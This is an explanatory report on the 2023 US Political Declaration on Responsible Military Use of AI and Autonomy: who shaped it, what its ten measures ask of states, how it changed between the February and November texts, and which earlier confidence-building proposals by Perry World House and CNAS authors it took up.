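# Perry World House Researchers and the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI

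## How the Declaration was made and what Horowitz did

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy gives governments non-binding guidance on how their armed forces should develop, deploy and use artificial intelligence (AI). It covers every military use of AI, from weapons to payroll software. The United States launched it in The Hague on 16 February 2023 and relaunched it on 1 November that year, with a revised text and the support of other governments. Michael C. Horowitz, a political scientist who directs Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania's policy institute, worked on the Declaration while on leave at the Pentagon. He later told the university's alumni magazine, the Penn Gazette, that one of the Declaration's sources was an article he had co-written at Perry World House with a former Penn undergraduate (Krueger, 2025).

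### Perry World House, Horowitz and Kahn

Perry World House opened on the Penn campus in September 2016 to connect scholars and students with people who work on international policy outside universities. It runs public events, hosts visiting fellows and publishes research. In February 2020 it published advice from a large group of Penn authors to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up and for which Horowitz was then a consultant.

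Horowitz came to Penn in 2007. In his first book, *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), he examines why some countries adopt military innovations and others fall behind. In his curriculum vitae, Horowitz (2024) lists himself as associate director of Perry World House from 2015, interim director from 2019 and director from 2020; Krueger dates the last appointment to July. In April 2022 he took leave to run the Pentagon's new Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, which dealt with AI, directed energy, biotechnology and hypersonic weapons. He left the Pentagon in August 2024 and returned to Perry World House.

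Horowitz spent 2013 at the Pentagon on a fellowship. From 2014 to 2017 and again from 2018 to 2022, he was a consultant to the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, which he then joined. Because he was also advising the Pentagon for most of his time in the leadership of Perry World House, it is hard to say that any one idea began at the university and moved to the government.

Lauren Kahn is the other link between Perry World House and the Declaration. She earned her bachelor's degree at Penn in 2019 and worked as one of Horowitz's undergraduate research assistants, on precision-guided weapons. According to her staff page at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, she was then a research fellow at Perry World House and helped to launch its project on emerging technologies and global politics. She and Horowitz co-wrote a number of articles, several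 of them on military AI. After working at the Council on Foreign Relations, she joined Georgetown, which later lent her to the Pentagon office that Horowitz had led.

*How the United States Can Set International Norms for Military Use* (Kahn, 2024) discussed the Declaration in January 2024, and its author's note listed Georgetown as Kahn's current post and no government job. She was at the Pentagon before the Biden administration ended, since she told Krueger that she used to visit the defense secretary's chief of staff there. She was back at Georgetown by February 2026, when she and Horowitz commented on a later summit in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*. None of these biographies places her in government while officials were writing either version of the Declaration, so any contribution she made to the text most likely came through her earlier articles.

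### From the Pentagon directive to the relaunch

On 25 January 2023, three weeks before the declaration's launch, the Defense Department reissued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapon systems. The directive does not ban any weapons. It requires several under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to approve an autonomous weapon, one that can select and engage targets without human intervention, before the department develops it and again before troops receive it. Some systems are exempt, such as those that protect a base from many missiles at once.

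Horowitz explained the directive's revision a year later at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, calling it "mostly a good governance move" (*The State of DOD AI and Autonomy Policy*, 2024). He said people outside the department suspected it of building killer robots in the basement, while some people inside thought the directive prohibited autonomous weapons. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapons policymaker departs for academia* credits him with a major role in the rewriting. Human Rights Watch (2023), which wants a treaty against such weapons, found that the new directive revised the 2012 policy without radically changing it. At CSIS, Horowitz also spoke of a "through line" from the directive to the Declaration.

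The Dutch government, with South Korea as co-host, held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023. About 2,000 people attended from governments, companies, universities and campaign groups. On the second day, representatives of 80 states met behind closed doors, according to Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*. The organisers had not invited Russia.

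Two easily confused documents came out of the two-day summit. The governments there adopted the host's text, the REAIM Call to Action, though Kahn later wrote that the Declaration was "first adopted" at the summit. The Declaration was an American paper that Bonnie Jenkins, the State Department's under secretary for arms control and international security, presented at the same event. She called it a possible focal point for international cooperation and said it would remain a US document for now, while Washington continued to seek comments from other states.

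The Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM Call to Action* (2023) has 25 points and is open to states, companies, universities and campaign groups. In most of the points, supporters recognise a problem or encourage an exchange of views. They accept, for instance, that they cannot foresee all the effects of military AI, and that adopting it too late may bring a military disadvantage while adopting it too early may cause inadvertent harm. The firmer passages say that data handling should respect international law and that supporters will work to keep humans responsible and accountable for decisions. The text invites states to write national strategies, in which they are free to work out the rest.

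The Declaration was only for states. Its February version had twelve guidelines, including legal reviews, rigorous testing and oversight by senior officials. A state that endorsed it would make a political commitment to implement the guidelines and to describe that commitment publicly. Just Security judged it the more specific and ambitious of the two documents and noted that neither refers to the other.

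Vagueness probably helped the Call to Action gather support. Fifty-seven governments backed it, including China and every other permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia. (The Dutch foreign minister, Hoekstra (2023), said "more than 60" in *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM summit closing event*, and press reports used that figure on the day. Just Security and the *American Journal of International Law* both give 57.) India, Brazil, South Africa and Israel did not back it. The Call to Action and the Declaration never had the same list of supporters. Israel later endorsed the Declaration, but China did not. Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence* reported that China recommended working through the United Nations.

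For more than eight months, the United States was the Declaration's only announced supporter. In June 2023 Horowitz told a panel in Washington that the country was "now working to bring other countries on board", according to a report by the Pentagon's news service (Clark, 2023, *DOD committed to ethical use of artificial intelligence*). *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), published on 30 October, still recorded no endorsing state. It also quoted an official of Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, who called the Declaration "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years". Such critics thought a voluntary text was worse than nothing because it might draw governments away from binding rules.

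Two days later Vice President Kamala Harris, who was in Britain for its AI Safety Summit, announced that 31 countries had endorsed the Declaration. By then the twelve guidelines had become ten measures. The State Department had promised in February to take comments from other governments. The revision came out together with their endorsements, which suggests that it did, but there is no public record of which government asked for which change.

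### Who wrote it

Krueger writes without qualification that Horowitz wrote the Declaration, and reports that he told her it was originally conceived on Penn's campus. His own quoted claim is narrower: an article of his was "one of the sources". An article can be a source for a text that its author did not draft. Krueger's profile is good evidence of what Horowitz was saying in 2025 about his influence, but weak evidence of who drafted the Declaration, because she gives no source for her statement and quotes no colleague who confirms it. Colin Kahl, the former under secretary of defense who hired Horowitz, does talk to her about policy documents Horowitz wrote. But Kahl describes "an instruction to the entire Department of Defense", which fits Directive 3000.09 much better than a statement addressed to other countries.

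Shawn Steene, an official who was involved, gave a different account twelve days after the relaunch. He advised on autonomous weapons policy in the same under secretary's office where Horowitz worked. He wrote a commentary for the Lieber Institute at West Point with Chris Jenks, a law professor and army legal adviser who had no part in the Declaration. *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023) credits, without naming anyone, "a number of individuals, civilian, and military" in the Defense and State Departments, along with allies and partners.

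Steene's testimony is first-hand and early, so it should count for more than a magazine profile in deciding whether one man produced the Declaration. But the sentence gives credit for "the Declaration and endorsements" together, so it does not settle whether allies changed the wording or only helped win support for it. The two men also say they wrote to promote the Declaration, and it helps a text seeking foreign endorsements to appear to have had many contributors. Even if the credit is shared, Horowitz, Steene or somebody at the State Department could have written a first draft that everyone else then amended.

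Horowitz gave an account similar to Steene's while he was still in office. "It was really a collaboration, I think, throughout the U.S. government", he said at CSIS in January 2024. Officials often talk this way about their departments' work, so the remark may be weak evidence, but he made it two months after the relaunch and long before the Gazette profile. DefenseScoop's report on his departure mentions his part in the directive and his international work on AI policy, but not the Declaration.

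Horowitz took part in making the Declaration as head of a Pentagon office whose work included AI policy. He may well have drafted some of it, but describing it as "written by Michael C. Horowitz" goes beyond what anyone has documented.

The same passage of the profile gives Horowitz a title he did not yet hold. Krueger calls him deputy assistant secretary of defense for force development and emerging capabilities at the time of the February 2023 launch, but in June 2023 Clark still called him director of the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office. The Pentagon merged that office with another, and Horowitz announced his new title on 11 July, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Perry World House Director Michael Horowitz to serve* (2023). He was therefore still director at the launch and had the higher post by the relaunch. The mistake is understandable, because his curriculum vitae puts both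 titles under a single entry for 2022 to 2024, and his Perry World House biography, *Michael C. Horowitz*, gives only the higher one for the whole period.

A second date in the profile is harder to reconcile with the record. Kahl told Krueger that during his 2013 fellowship Horowitz helped draft one of the department's first directives on autonomous weapons. But the department had already issued Directive 3000.09 on 21 November 2012, and Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) describes it as the first policy that any country had announced on fully autonomous weapons. Paul Scharre led the working group that drafted it, according to his think tank's introduction to Scharre (2023). Horowitz often wrote with Scharre in later years, but his fellowship began after the directive was issued.

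*A Penn Professor's Year at the Pentagon Informs His Teaching*, published by Penn Today soon after Horowitz returned to campus, describes his work in 2013 on budget cuts and their effect on strategy in Asia, the Quadrennial Defense Review, and drone policy. It does not mention a directive on autonomy. Kahl, who did not head the Pentagon's policy office until years later, was recalling someone he had known since teaching him at a debate camp when Horowitz was fifteen. Kahl may have been thinking of follow-up work, or he may have dated the 2023 revision ten years too early. There is good evidence only for Horowitz's work on the revision.

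## What the text asks of states

The November 2023 text, *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, fills two pages in the version from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. It has an opening paragraph of principles, ten measures (A to J), six commitments and a paragraph of definitions. The measures are things states "should" do, but the commitments are things endorsing states "will" do, and the first is to implement the measures.

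### Scope and definitions

The Declaration says artificial intelligence "may be understood" as a machine's ability to do work that would normally take a human mind, such as recognising patterns or making predictions. It describes autonomy as a spectrum that involves a system operating without further human intervention after activation. The phrase "may be understood" leaves governments free to keep their own definitions, which probably made the text easier to endorse. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* reports that governments in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons had not agreed on a definition of "lethal autonomous weapons systems".

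Steene and Jenks stress in their commentary that "military AI capabilities" covers more than weapons. The term includes software that merges intelligence data, advises commanders, keeps accounts or helps choose people for promotion. The same ten measures have to apply to a payroll program and a missile, which helps explain why so many of them contain qualifiers such as "appropriate".

### The ten measures

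Suppose an army buys a tool that scans drone video and draws a box around anything it classifies as a vehicle. An analyst looks at each box and decides whether to report it. The tool doesn't fire weapons, but its output may reach officers planning a strike.

Under Measure A, states should ensure that their military organisations adopt and implement "these principles", which presumably means the rest of the list. Steene and Jenks read it as a call for work inside the armed forces in addition to the political endorsement. In the illustration, the army would need an order applying the measures to the software it buys, and the contract with the supplier would have to reflect that order. The Stockholm research institute SIPRI (2026) describes military procurement as a way for states to carry out policy commitments, and argues that it can serve responsible military AI only if states deliberately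 structure it to do so. The army could publish its order at little risk, but it would be more likely to keep the contract confidential.

Measures B to D deal with law, senior oversight and bias. Under B, states should take "appropriate steps, such as legal reviews", to ensure that they use military AI lawfully. Legal review is only an example, and Steene and Jenks also count training in the law of armed conflict and systems for reporting violations among the possible steps. An army might therefore claim to satisfy B without a separate legal review of the vehicle tool. States should also consider using AI to protect civilians better than the law requires. The army might, for instance, use the same tool to look for buses and ambulances near a planned strike.

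Under C, senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of AI with "high-consequence applications", a term the text does not define. Steene and Jenks give the senior reviews under Directive 3000.09 as an example. Those reviews are for autonomous weapons, and the vehicle tool engages no targets, so a state that copied only the American rule would leave the tool out of senior review. But a wrong box could contribute to a strike on a civilian car, and the army itself would decide whether that makes the tool high-consequence.

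Under Measure D, states should take "proactive steps to minimize unintended bias". Steene and Jenks prefer "minimize" to "eliminate" because nobody could eliminate unintended bias altogether. They also explain that an army may build in some biases on purpose. Promotion software, for example, could favour air defence officers or people who speak a needed language. An army might likewise set the vehicle tool to flag too much, because it would rather check false alarms than miss a tank. D does not cover these intended biases, but it would apply if the tool mistook tractors in farmland for military trucks because it had learned from desert footage. An auditor could distinguish intended from unintended bias only if the army had written down beforehand which biases it wanted.

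The records for measures B to D would include a legal opinion or training register, a senior official's signed approval, and error rates for different kinds of terrain and vehicle. Military lawyers and the officials in charge would see these records, but none of the three measures gives anyone outside the government access to them.

Measures E to G cover personnel and documentation. Under Measure E, "relevant personnel" should exercise "appropriate care". Steene and Jenks write that the measure says "relevant" because different people develop, deploy and use a system, and many personnel have no involvement with it. On "care", they quote a 2022 Pentagon strategy that calls for considering risks from the start of a project while keeping development at the pace national defence needs. Under that reading, a programme manager could weigh care against the speed of development.

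Measure F has the clearest limit on outside scrutiny. An AI system's methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation should be transparent to, and auditable by, a state's own "relevant defense personnel". Steene and Jenks add that F is not meant to require that anyone outside the state's defence establishment be able to audit them. For the vehicle tool, the file would hold a list of the training footage, the instructions given to the people who labelled it, and a history of each version. The supplier holds most of this material, so the army would have to secure access to all of it in the contract. Members of parliament, allied governments and the families of people killed in a mistaken strike gain no right to see the file, though a state may choose to show it to them.

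Under G, people who use or approve a system should be trained to understand it well enough to judge its output in context and to reduce the risk of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. The army's analysts would need to know how often the tool is wrong and in what conditions. A log of how often they reject a box would be better evidence of this than attendance sheets, which would show only that they took a course. If an analyst has accepted a thousand boxes in a row, either the tool is exceptionally good or the analyst isn't checking them.

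The last three measures cover engineering, testing and shut-off. A system should have "explicit, well-defined uses" (H) because, Steene and Jenks argue, vaguer uses make unintended results more likely. Its safety, security and effectiveness should undergo "appropriate and rigorous" testing within those uses and throughout its life (I). If the army had defined the vehicle tool's use as flagging vehicles in daylight video for an analyst to check, using it at night or to choose targets would be a new use that the earlier tests did not cover. Steene and Jenks read "appropriate" to mean that tests should be stricter where failure would do more damage. If a system keeps learning after deployment, the state should also make sure that its critical safety features have not deteriorated.

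Measure J calls for "appropriate safeguards" against failure, such as the ability to detect unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate a system that does not behave as intended. Steene and Jenks apply the same sliding scale to safeguards. Their example is the automatic self-destruct system on a space rocket, which reacts much faster than a person could, so a safeguard under J may itself be autonomous. The vehicle tool might need only a warning when fog makes the video worse than anything in the tests, and a switch that returns the analyst to the plain picture. The army would keep a statement of permitted use, test reports and a log of failures. Its testers and commanders would see them, and the supplier would probably see some.

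### Six commitments and no inspectors

Besides implementing the measures, endorsing states will:

- make public their commitment to the Declaration and release "appropriate information" about how they are implementing it;
- support other appropriate efforts to ensure responsible and lawful use;
- continue discussions among themselves;
- promote the measures' effective implementation, and refine them or add new ones;
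- engage the rest of the international community, "without prejudice" to related talks elsewhere.

The promise to release information is the most useful one to an outsider, but each state decides what information is appropriate to release. The text sets no deadline or format and names no body to receive reports. In the illustration, the army could publish its AI policy, state that it tests its systems, and withhold the vehicle tool's error rates because an enemy could exploit them. That is a reasonable ground for secrecy, but a careless army could publish the same policy, and a reader couldn't tell the two armies apart.

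The Declaration is non-binding. It neither adds to nor alters a state's obligations under international law, and it provides for no inspections or penalties. On the day of the first launch, Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association, a Washington group, wrote in *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023) that a state could endorse the principles, claim to follow them and then violate them "with impunity". The remaining deterrent is loss of reputation, which works only if others find out about a violation.

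Michael Schmitt, a specialist in the law of armed conflict, warned that states might conclude that everything on a non-binding list is optional, when some of it is already law. In his comment in Duke University's *The law and the U.S.’ new declaration on military uses of AI* (2023), he gave legal review of new weapons as an example and wanted a caveat to that effect. The November text partly addresses this concern with a new sentence in its opening paragraph, which says that military use of AI "must" comply with applicable international law. But the text still uses "should" for legal reviews, without noting that they may be compulsory anyway.

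The Declaration does little to restrain a government that changes its policy, as the United States has since shown. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The order does not necessarily breach measure H, because the Pentagon could still define a specific use each time it deploys a model. But the Declaration has no procedure for complaints from endorsing states that consider it a breach.

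### From twelve practices to ten measures

The Duke University post and Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* both reproduce the twelve practices listed in February. Only the practice on well-defined uses appears word for word in the November list.

| Subject, in February's order | February 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | "Effective steps" so that states "only" use AI lawfully | B: "appropriate steps"; no "only"; new sentence on protecting civilians |
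| Nuclear weapons | Human control over actions critical to their use | No equivalent |
| Senior oversight | "All" AI with high-consequence applications | C: no "all"; oversight should be effective and appropriate |
| Principles | States "adopt, publish, and implement" principles | A: armed forces "adopt and implement these principles" |
| Care | Appropriate care, "including appropriate levels of human judgment" | E: appropriate care |
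| Bias | "Deliberate steps" | D: "proactive steps" |
| Auditing | Auditable methods, data and documents | F: transparent to and auditable by a state's own defence personnel |
| Training | Enough understanding for judgments in context | G: adds automation bias |
| Defined uses | Explicit and well-defined | H: same wording |
| Testing | Rigorous testing; a monitoring process for systems that keep learning | I: same testing; monitoring is one way to check safety features |
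| Shut-off | Build in the ability to detect problems and to deactivate systems | J: "appropriate safeguards", with these abilities as examples |
| Further talks | Continued discussions, including on exports | Moved to the commitments; no mention of exports |

Depp (2024), in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, attributes most of the changes to haggling over individual words. Apart from the nuclear clause, he regards them all as improvements or "exceedingly minor". The additions on automation bias and civilians strengthen the text, but he judges the rest too favorably. The February text called on states to build systems that they could switch off, whereas the November text gave a shut-off as one example of a suitable safeguard. This is a weaker request, though there may be a practical reason for it, since some weapons are hard to recall once launched. Depp also thinks the auditing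 measure became stronger because it now requires transparency as well. The same edit specified who the auditors are, which the February text had left open.

The revision kept the pledge to continue discussions but moved it into the commitments. It dropped a line about applying the practices to exports of military AI. That omission matters most to countries that buy such systems from abroad.

The word "publish" was also removed, so a state no longer has to make its principles public. The commitment to release information about implementation partly makes up for this. That commitment was probably new in November, because summaries of the February commitments by MeriTalk, a technology news site, and by Inside Unmanned Systems mention a public commitment to the practices but not the release of information about implementing them.

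The largest cut was the nuclear clause, under which states in the February version were to maintain "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on the use of nuclear weapons. France, Britain and the United States had made the same pledge in a 2022 working paper connected with the Non-Proliferation Treaty (SIPRI 2025). After a briefing by American officials, Defense One's *US Woos Other Nations for Military-AI Ethics Pact* (2023) called the clause one of the Declaration's key aspects.

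The only documented reason for the clause's removal comes from Depp, then a researcher at a Washington think tank, who writes that many of the signatories were reluctant to legitimise nuclear weapons by agreeing to constrain them. He cites no official or document for this, and the US government does not appear to have explained the change. His account is still plausible, because the clause referred to "sovereign decisions" about using nuclear weapons, and a government that wants to abolish them could well object to wording that treats such decisions as a state's right.

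The Duke University post had also warned in February that if a text requires human control only for nuclear weapons, a lawyer may infer that other weapons do not need it. Deleting the clause removed the basis for that inference, but nobody has given this as the reason for the deletion.

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed outside the Declaration that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. Their statement was narrower than the February clause. That clause also covered actions that inform the decision, so it might have applied to software that interprets early-warning data. But the statement had China's agreement, which the Declaration lacks.

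The November text dropped the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", and there is no documented reason for the change. The phrase comes from Pentagon policy. CNAS's *The US and 30 Other Nations Agree to Set Guardrails* explains that, under this policy, autonomous systems should let commanders and operators exercise such judgment over the use of force. Other governments may have disliked adopting American wording, but that is a guess. The November text still calls for a "responsible human chain of command and control" and for trained people who can make judgments in context, but it no longer includes even a loose standard for how much human judgment a weapon must allow.

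### The dispute over a treaty

Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons attacked the Declaration from the first day. In *USA announces feeble Political Declaration* (2023), Stop Killer Robots objected that it prohibits nothing, not even weapons that people cannot meaningfully control or that target human beings. It also does not limit where or for how long a weapon may operate. The group called this a step back for the United States, which had joined five allies in a UN proposal recognising that some autonomous weapons must be prohibited. In Gizmodo's *Stop Killer Robot calls the Pentagon’s directive ‘the most backwards position’*, one of the group's officials called the text "toxic" and an attempt to undermine efforts towards a treaty.

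According to Breaking Defense's *‘Not the right time’* (2023), American officials replied that a ban would be premature, and too narrow because it would leave out most military uses of AI. In their view, the law of war already applies to the new systems, and states can agree on good practice sooner than on a treaty. Joshua Dorosin, an American delegate to the UN talks, argued in 2021 that a non-binding code of conduct was "the best way to make progress".

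The campaigners are plainly right about prohibitions, since neither version names a weapon that states must not build or use. They overstate their case when they say the text ignores reliability, traceability and the need to understand a system, because the February practices already included testing, auditable documents and training. It is harder to judge from the wording whether the Declaration undermines a treaty. Endorsing states promise to act "without prejudice" to talks elsewhere, so they remain free to support a ban. But the campaigners object mainly to the Declaration's diplomatic effect. A fact sheet that Steene and Jenks quote gives them some support, because it lists preserving states' ability to develop and use military AI among the Declaration's goals.

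The American point about breadth is sound. All ten measures apply to the vehicle-flagging tool, but a treaty on autonomous weapons would probably not cover it, because an analyst stands between the tool and any attack. The argument from existing law is weaker. International humanitarian law applies, as the Declaration repeats, but this does not show that the law is sufficient. Measure I calls only for "appropriate and rigorous" testing and does not specify how much is enough before an army fields a system.

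Within nine months, 31 other countries had backed the United States' text. The UN talks, held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, have been running in some form since 2014. At the convention's review conference in November 2026, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but the conference did not open treaty negotiations. Russia rejected the word "negotiate", and governments agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status they left open, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). The officials who expected a voluntary text to move faster were right. But the UN talks work by consensus, and the United States was one of the governments resisting a treaty, so it helped cause the delay that its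 argument for a voluntary text relies on.

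## Where the content came from: confidence-building proposals and Pentagon policy

Horowitz regards the Declaration as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step states take to lower the risk of misreading one another. He had proposed such measures for military AI in several publications before he joined the Pentagon in April 2022. But the Pentagon already had principles for AI, and much of the Declaration repeats them almost word for word.

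### How confidence-building measures work

During the Cold War, American and Soviet warships often shadowed each other at close range. An American captain who saw a Soviet destroyer turn across his bow had to guess whether its crew was harassing him, had made a mistake or was about to attack. If he guessed wrong, the two nuclear powers could start shooting without either government having decided to.

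In 1972, after five years of negotiation, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. Horowitz and Paul Scharre describe it in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report for the Center for a New American Security, the Washington think tank where Scharre works. The agreement regulated dangerous manoeuvres and harassment, gave the navies ways to notify each other of ship movements and the presence of submarines, and set up regular consultations. Neither navy had to give up any ships, whereas under arms control states agree to forgo certain weapons or ways of using them.

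The agreement worked without penalties because neither government wanted to start a war by accident. A captain who kept his distance also protected his own ship. Horowitz and Scharre think the ideal rule is one that a state would harm itself by breaking. Their example is the ban on refusing to take prisoners, since an army that kills soldiers who surrender gives the remaining enemy soldiers a reason to fight to the death. Rules fail when states benefit from breaking them. Before the First World War, the law of the sea limited how warships could attack merchant ships, but submarines had to surface to comply, which exposed them to attack and led to unrestricted submarine warfare.

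Such measures have a mixed record. Horowitz (2026) judges in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that the 1972 agreement reduced the risk of accidental conflict, "albeit mildly". The United States and China signed agreements on encounters at sea and in the air in 1998 and 2014, but incidents continued. India and China clashed on their Himalayan border in 2020 despite a series of such measures. Horowitz and Scharre think the measures still saved lives, because both armies generally avoided using firearms, in line with agreements from 1996 and 2005.

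### The proposals of 2020 to 2022

In *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, published in *Orbis*, Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney (2020) argued for applying confidence-building measures to AI. In their view, states can't be certain how a new technology changes the implicit rules of warfare until armies have used it in combat, but talking to one another could help them learn sooner. They doubted that Cold War measures would succeed unless states adapted them to present conditions.

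In January 2021, eight days before Joe Biden took office, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published *How Joe Biden can use confidence-building measures for military uses of AI* (Horowitz and Kahn 2021). The article argued that his administration could work with other countries to reduce the risk of inadvertent conflict while still pursuing American military leadership. These aims can conflict. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* advises states not to describe their AI as giving them an unprecedented and decisive advantage, since rivals who feel insecure may rush to deploy their own. China may likewise take the American pursuit of leadership as a reason to doubt American reassurances.

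Horowitz and Kahn returned to the subject that October in *The Washington Quarterly* with "Leading in Artificial Intelligence through Confidence Building Measures", which distinguished three dangers. A system may malfunction and cause an accident. Leaders or operators may use a working system badly and make a crisis worse. Uncertainty about how algorithms behave may also prevent a state from signalling clearly to an adversary, leading to a war neither wanted.

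Horowitz's report with Scharre, which CNAS published on the same day as the *Bulletin* article, has the most detailed list of risks and remedies. Suppose an uncrewed patrol boat fires on another country's coastguard. The coastguard's government has to decide whether someone ordered the shot or the software did something nobody foresaw. Horowitz and Scharre accept that human crews create similar doubts. But they argue that a human officer can follow guidance such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", while a machine follows its programming even when the situation has changed. This contrast has weakened since 2021 because newer AI models can interpret broad instructions, though the other government still can't see what instructions the boat had.

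A boat without a radio link also can't receive word that its government has agreed to a ceasefire. Horowitz and Scharre compared this to the Battle of New Orleans, which British and American troops fought because news of a peace treaty had not reached them. Horowitz and Scharre also feared that militaries would cut testing because each expected its rivals to field new systems first.

Their main remedy for dangerous encounters was an "international autonomous incidents agreement", modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. States would agree on how their uncrewed ships and aircraft behave near each other, share information about deployments in disputed areas, and perhaps set up a hotline. Outsiders can't inspect a drone's code, but they could check whether it follows the rules by watching what it does. One possible rule is that an autonomous system never fires first. If every country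 adopted it, two such systems wouldn't start shooting at each other unless one malfunctioned or somebody cheated.

Other proposals had more obvious problems. Paint, lights or radio signals could show how autonomous a vehicle is, but a military might use false markings, and even accurate ones might confuse observers. States could keep autonomous systems out of certain areas, but the riskiest areas are often disputed territory. Publishing testing methods might help an adversary build more reliable weapons.

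Horowitz and Scharre offered these as "preliminary concepts" to examine, without specifically advocating any of them. They also suggested a non-binding code of conduct or statement of principles. They thought the major military powers would ideally support it, but that a statement by like-minded countries could still have some value. They warned that states might quarrel over details or set up rival forums, and that a general code might take momentum away from more specific agreements.

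They proposed that states keep humans in control of nuclear launch decisions and put no nuclear weapons on uncrewed submarines or aircraft. Kahn (2022) took up both ideas that November in *Mending the “Broken Arrow”* and suggested a non-binding joint declaration by the five major nuclear powers. In her view, these states would give up nothing by promising to keep humans in control, because they already did so.

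### Which article Horowitz meant

Horowitz called an article co-written by a former Penn undergraduate a source of the Declaration, but Krueger's profile doesn't name the article or the former student. Kahn fits the description, and three of Kahn and Horowitz's joint articles deal with confidence-building measures.

Horowitz could have meant any of the three articles, but the *Bulletin* article fits his remark best. He and Kahn are its only authors, and the journal's author notes place both at Perry World House. Perry World House lists the *Orbis* article among its publications, but that article has a third author, Casey Mahoney, whom Horowitz didn't mention. The *Washington Quarterly* article is also by Horowitz and Kahn alone, and it is the one Perry World House staff cited in 2025 when they recommended such measures for military AI. But Kahn had moved to the Council on Foreign Relations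 by November 2022, so she may no longer have been at Perry World House when it came out.

He can't have meant the report he wrote with Scharre, because Scharre was not a Penn undergraduate. Kahn did not co-write that report, though its acknowledgments thank her for work on production and design, and its notes cite articles she wrote with Horowitz. This matters because the report closely resembles the Declaration, and Perry World House did not publish it.

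The Air Force Office of Scientific Research and the Minerva Research Initiative, a Defense Department social science programme, also partly funded the *Bulletin* article. This funding is not evidence that the department shaped the argument, but it is another reason not to treat the university and the government as separate sources of ideas.

### What the Declaration took up

| Proposal | Where it appears | Result in the Declaration |
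|---|---|---|
| Non-binding statement of principles | CNAS | The Declaration itself |
| Public support for rigorous testing | CNAS | Measure I |
| Publishing how a military tests its AI | CNAS | Partly: states release "appropriate information" on implementation |
| International testing standards | CNAS | Never included |
| Dialogue between states | Horowitz and colleagues; CNAS | Continued talks among endorsing states |
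| Human control of nuclear launch | CNAS; Kahn | In the February text, dropped in November |
| No nuclear weapons on uncrewed submarines or aircraft | CNAS; Kahn | Never included |
| Rules for encounters between autonomous vehicles | CNAS | Never included |
| Markings and off-limits areas | CNAS | Never included |

Apart from the talks, the Declaration adopted only proposals that a state can carry out alone, within its own forces. Unlike the Incidents at Sea Agreement, it left out everything that would apply when two militaries meet. Better testing might make an uncrewed boat less likely to ram a foreign ship, but if the boat did ram one, the Declaration would give the other navy no hotline to call and no agreed rule for judging what had happened.

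One likely reason for the gap is that rules for encounters need the rival's agreement. If the United States and its allies agreed on how their own drone boats should pass each other, the rules would cover only encounters that were unlikely to start a war anyway. A state can adopt general principles, however, whether or not its adversaries do. In Breaking Defense's *DoD hoping to build international cooperation on responsible AI, autonomy* (2024), Horowitz called the norms "things that all countries should be able to get behind". That may well be true of testing and training, but because such norms are so widely acceptable, agreeing on them does little to settle a dispute at sea.

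### The Pentagon's principles and NATO's

Most of the Declaration's wording comes from Pentagon policy. In 2019 the Defense Innovation Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, proposed principles for military AI, and the department adopted them in early 2020, several months before the *Orbis* article. They require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Horowitz and Scharre reprinted them in an appendix to their report, so readers can compare them with the Declaration line by line.

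Under the "Equitable" principle, the department will take "deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias". The February text kept that phrase, but the November text changed "deliberate steps" to "proactive steps", the opening words of NATO's principle on bias. Steene and Jenks confirm that Measure D is based on the Pentagon principle and call it very similar to NATO's. The one-word change could be a coincidence, but it looks as if whoever revised the February text consulted NATO's principles. Many of the governments whose support Washington wanted were NATO members.

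Measure F also moved closer to the Pentagon's 2020 wording in the November text, which added transparency and named "relevant defense personnel" as the auditors. The Pentagon's "Traceable" principle had already called for "transparent and auditable" methods, data sources and documentation, and had referred to "relevant personnel".

The remaining principles match just as well:

- "Responsible" calls for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and Measure E for "appropriate care".
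- "Reliable" supplies the "explicit, well-defined uses" of Measure H. It also supplies most of Measure I, including the testing of "safety, security, and effectiveness" over a system's whole life.
- "Governable" supplies the rest of H, on engineering systems to fulfil their intended functions. The examples of safeguards in Measure J, such as the ability to "disengage or deactivate" a system, come from it too.

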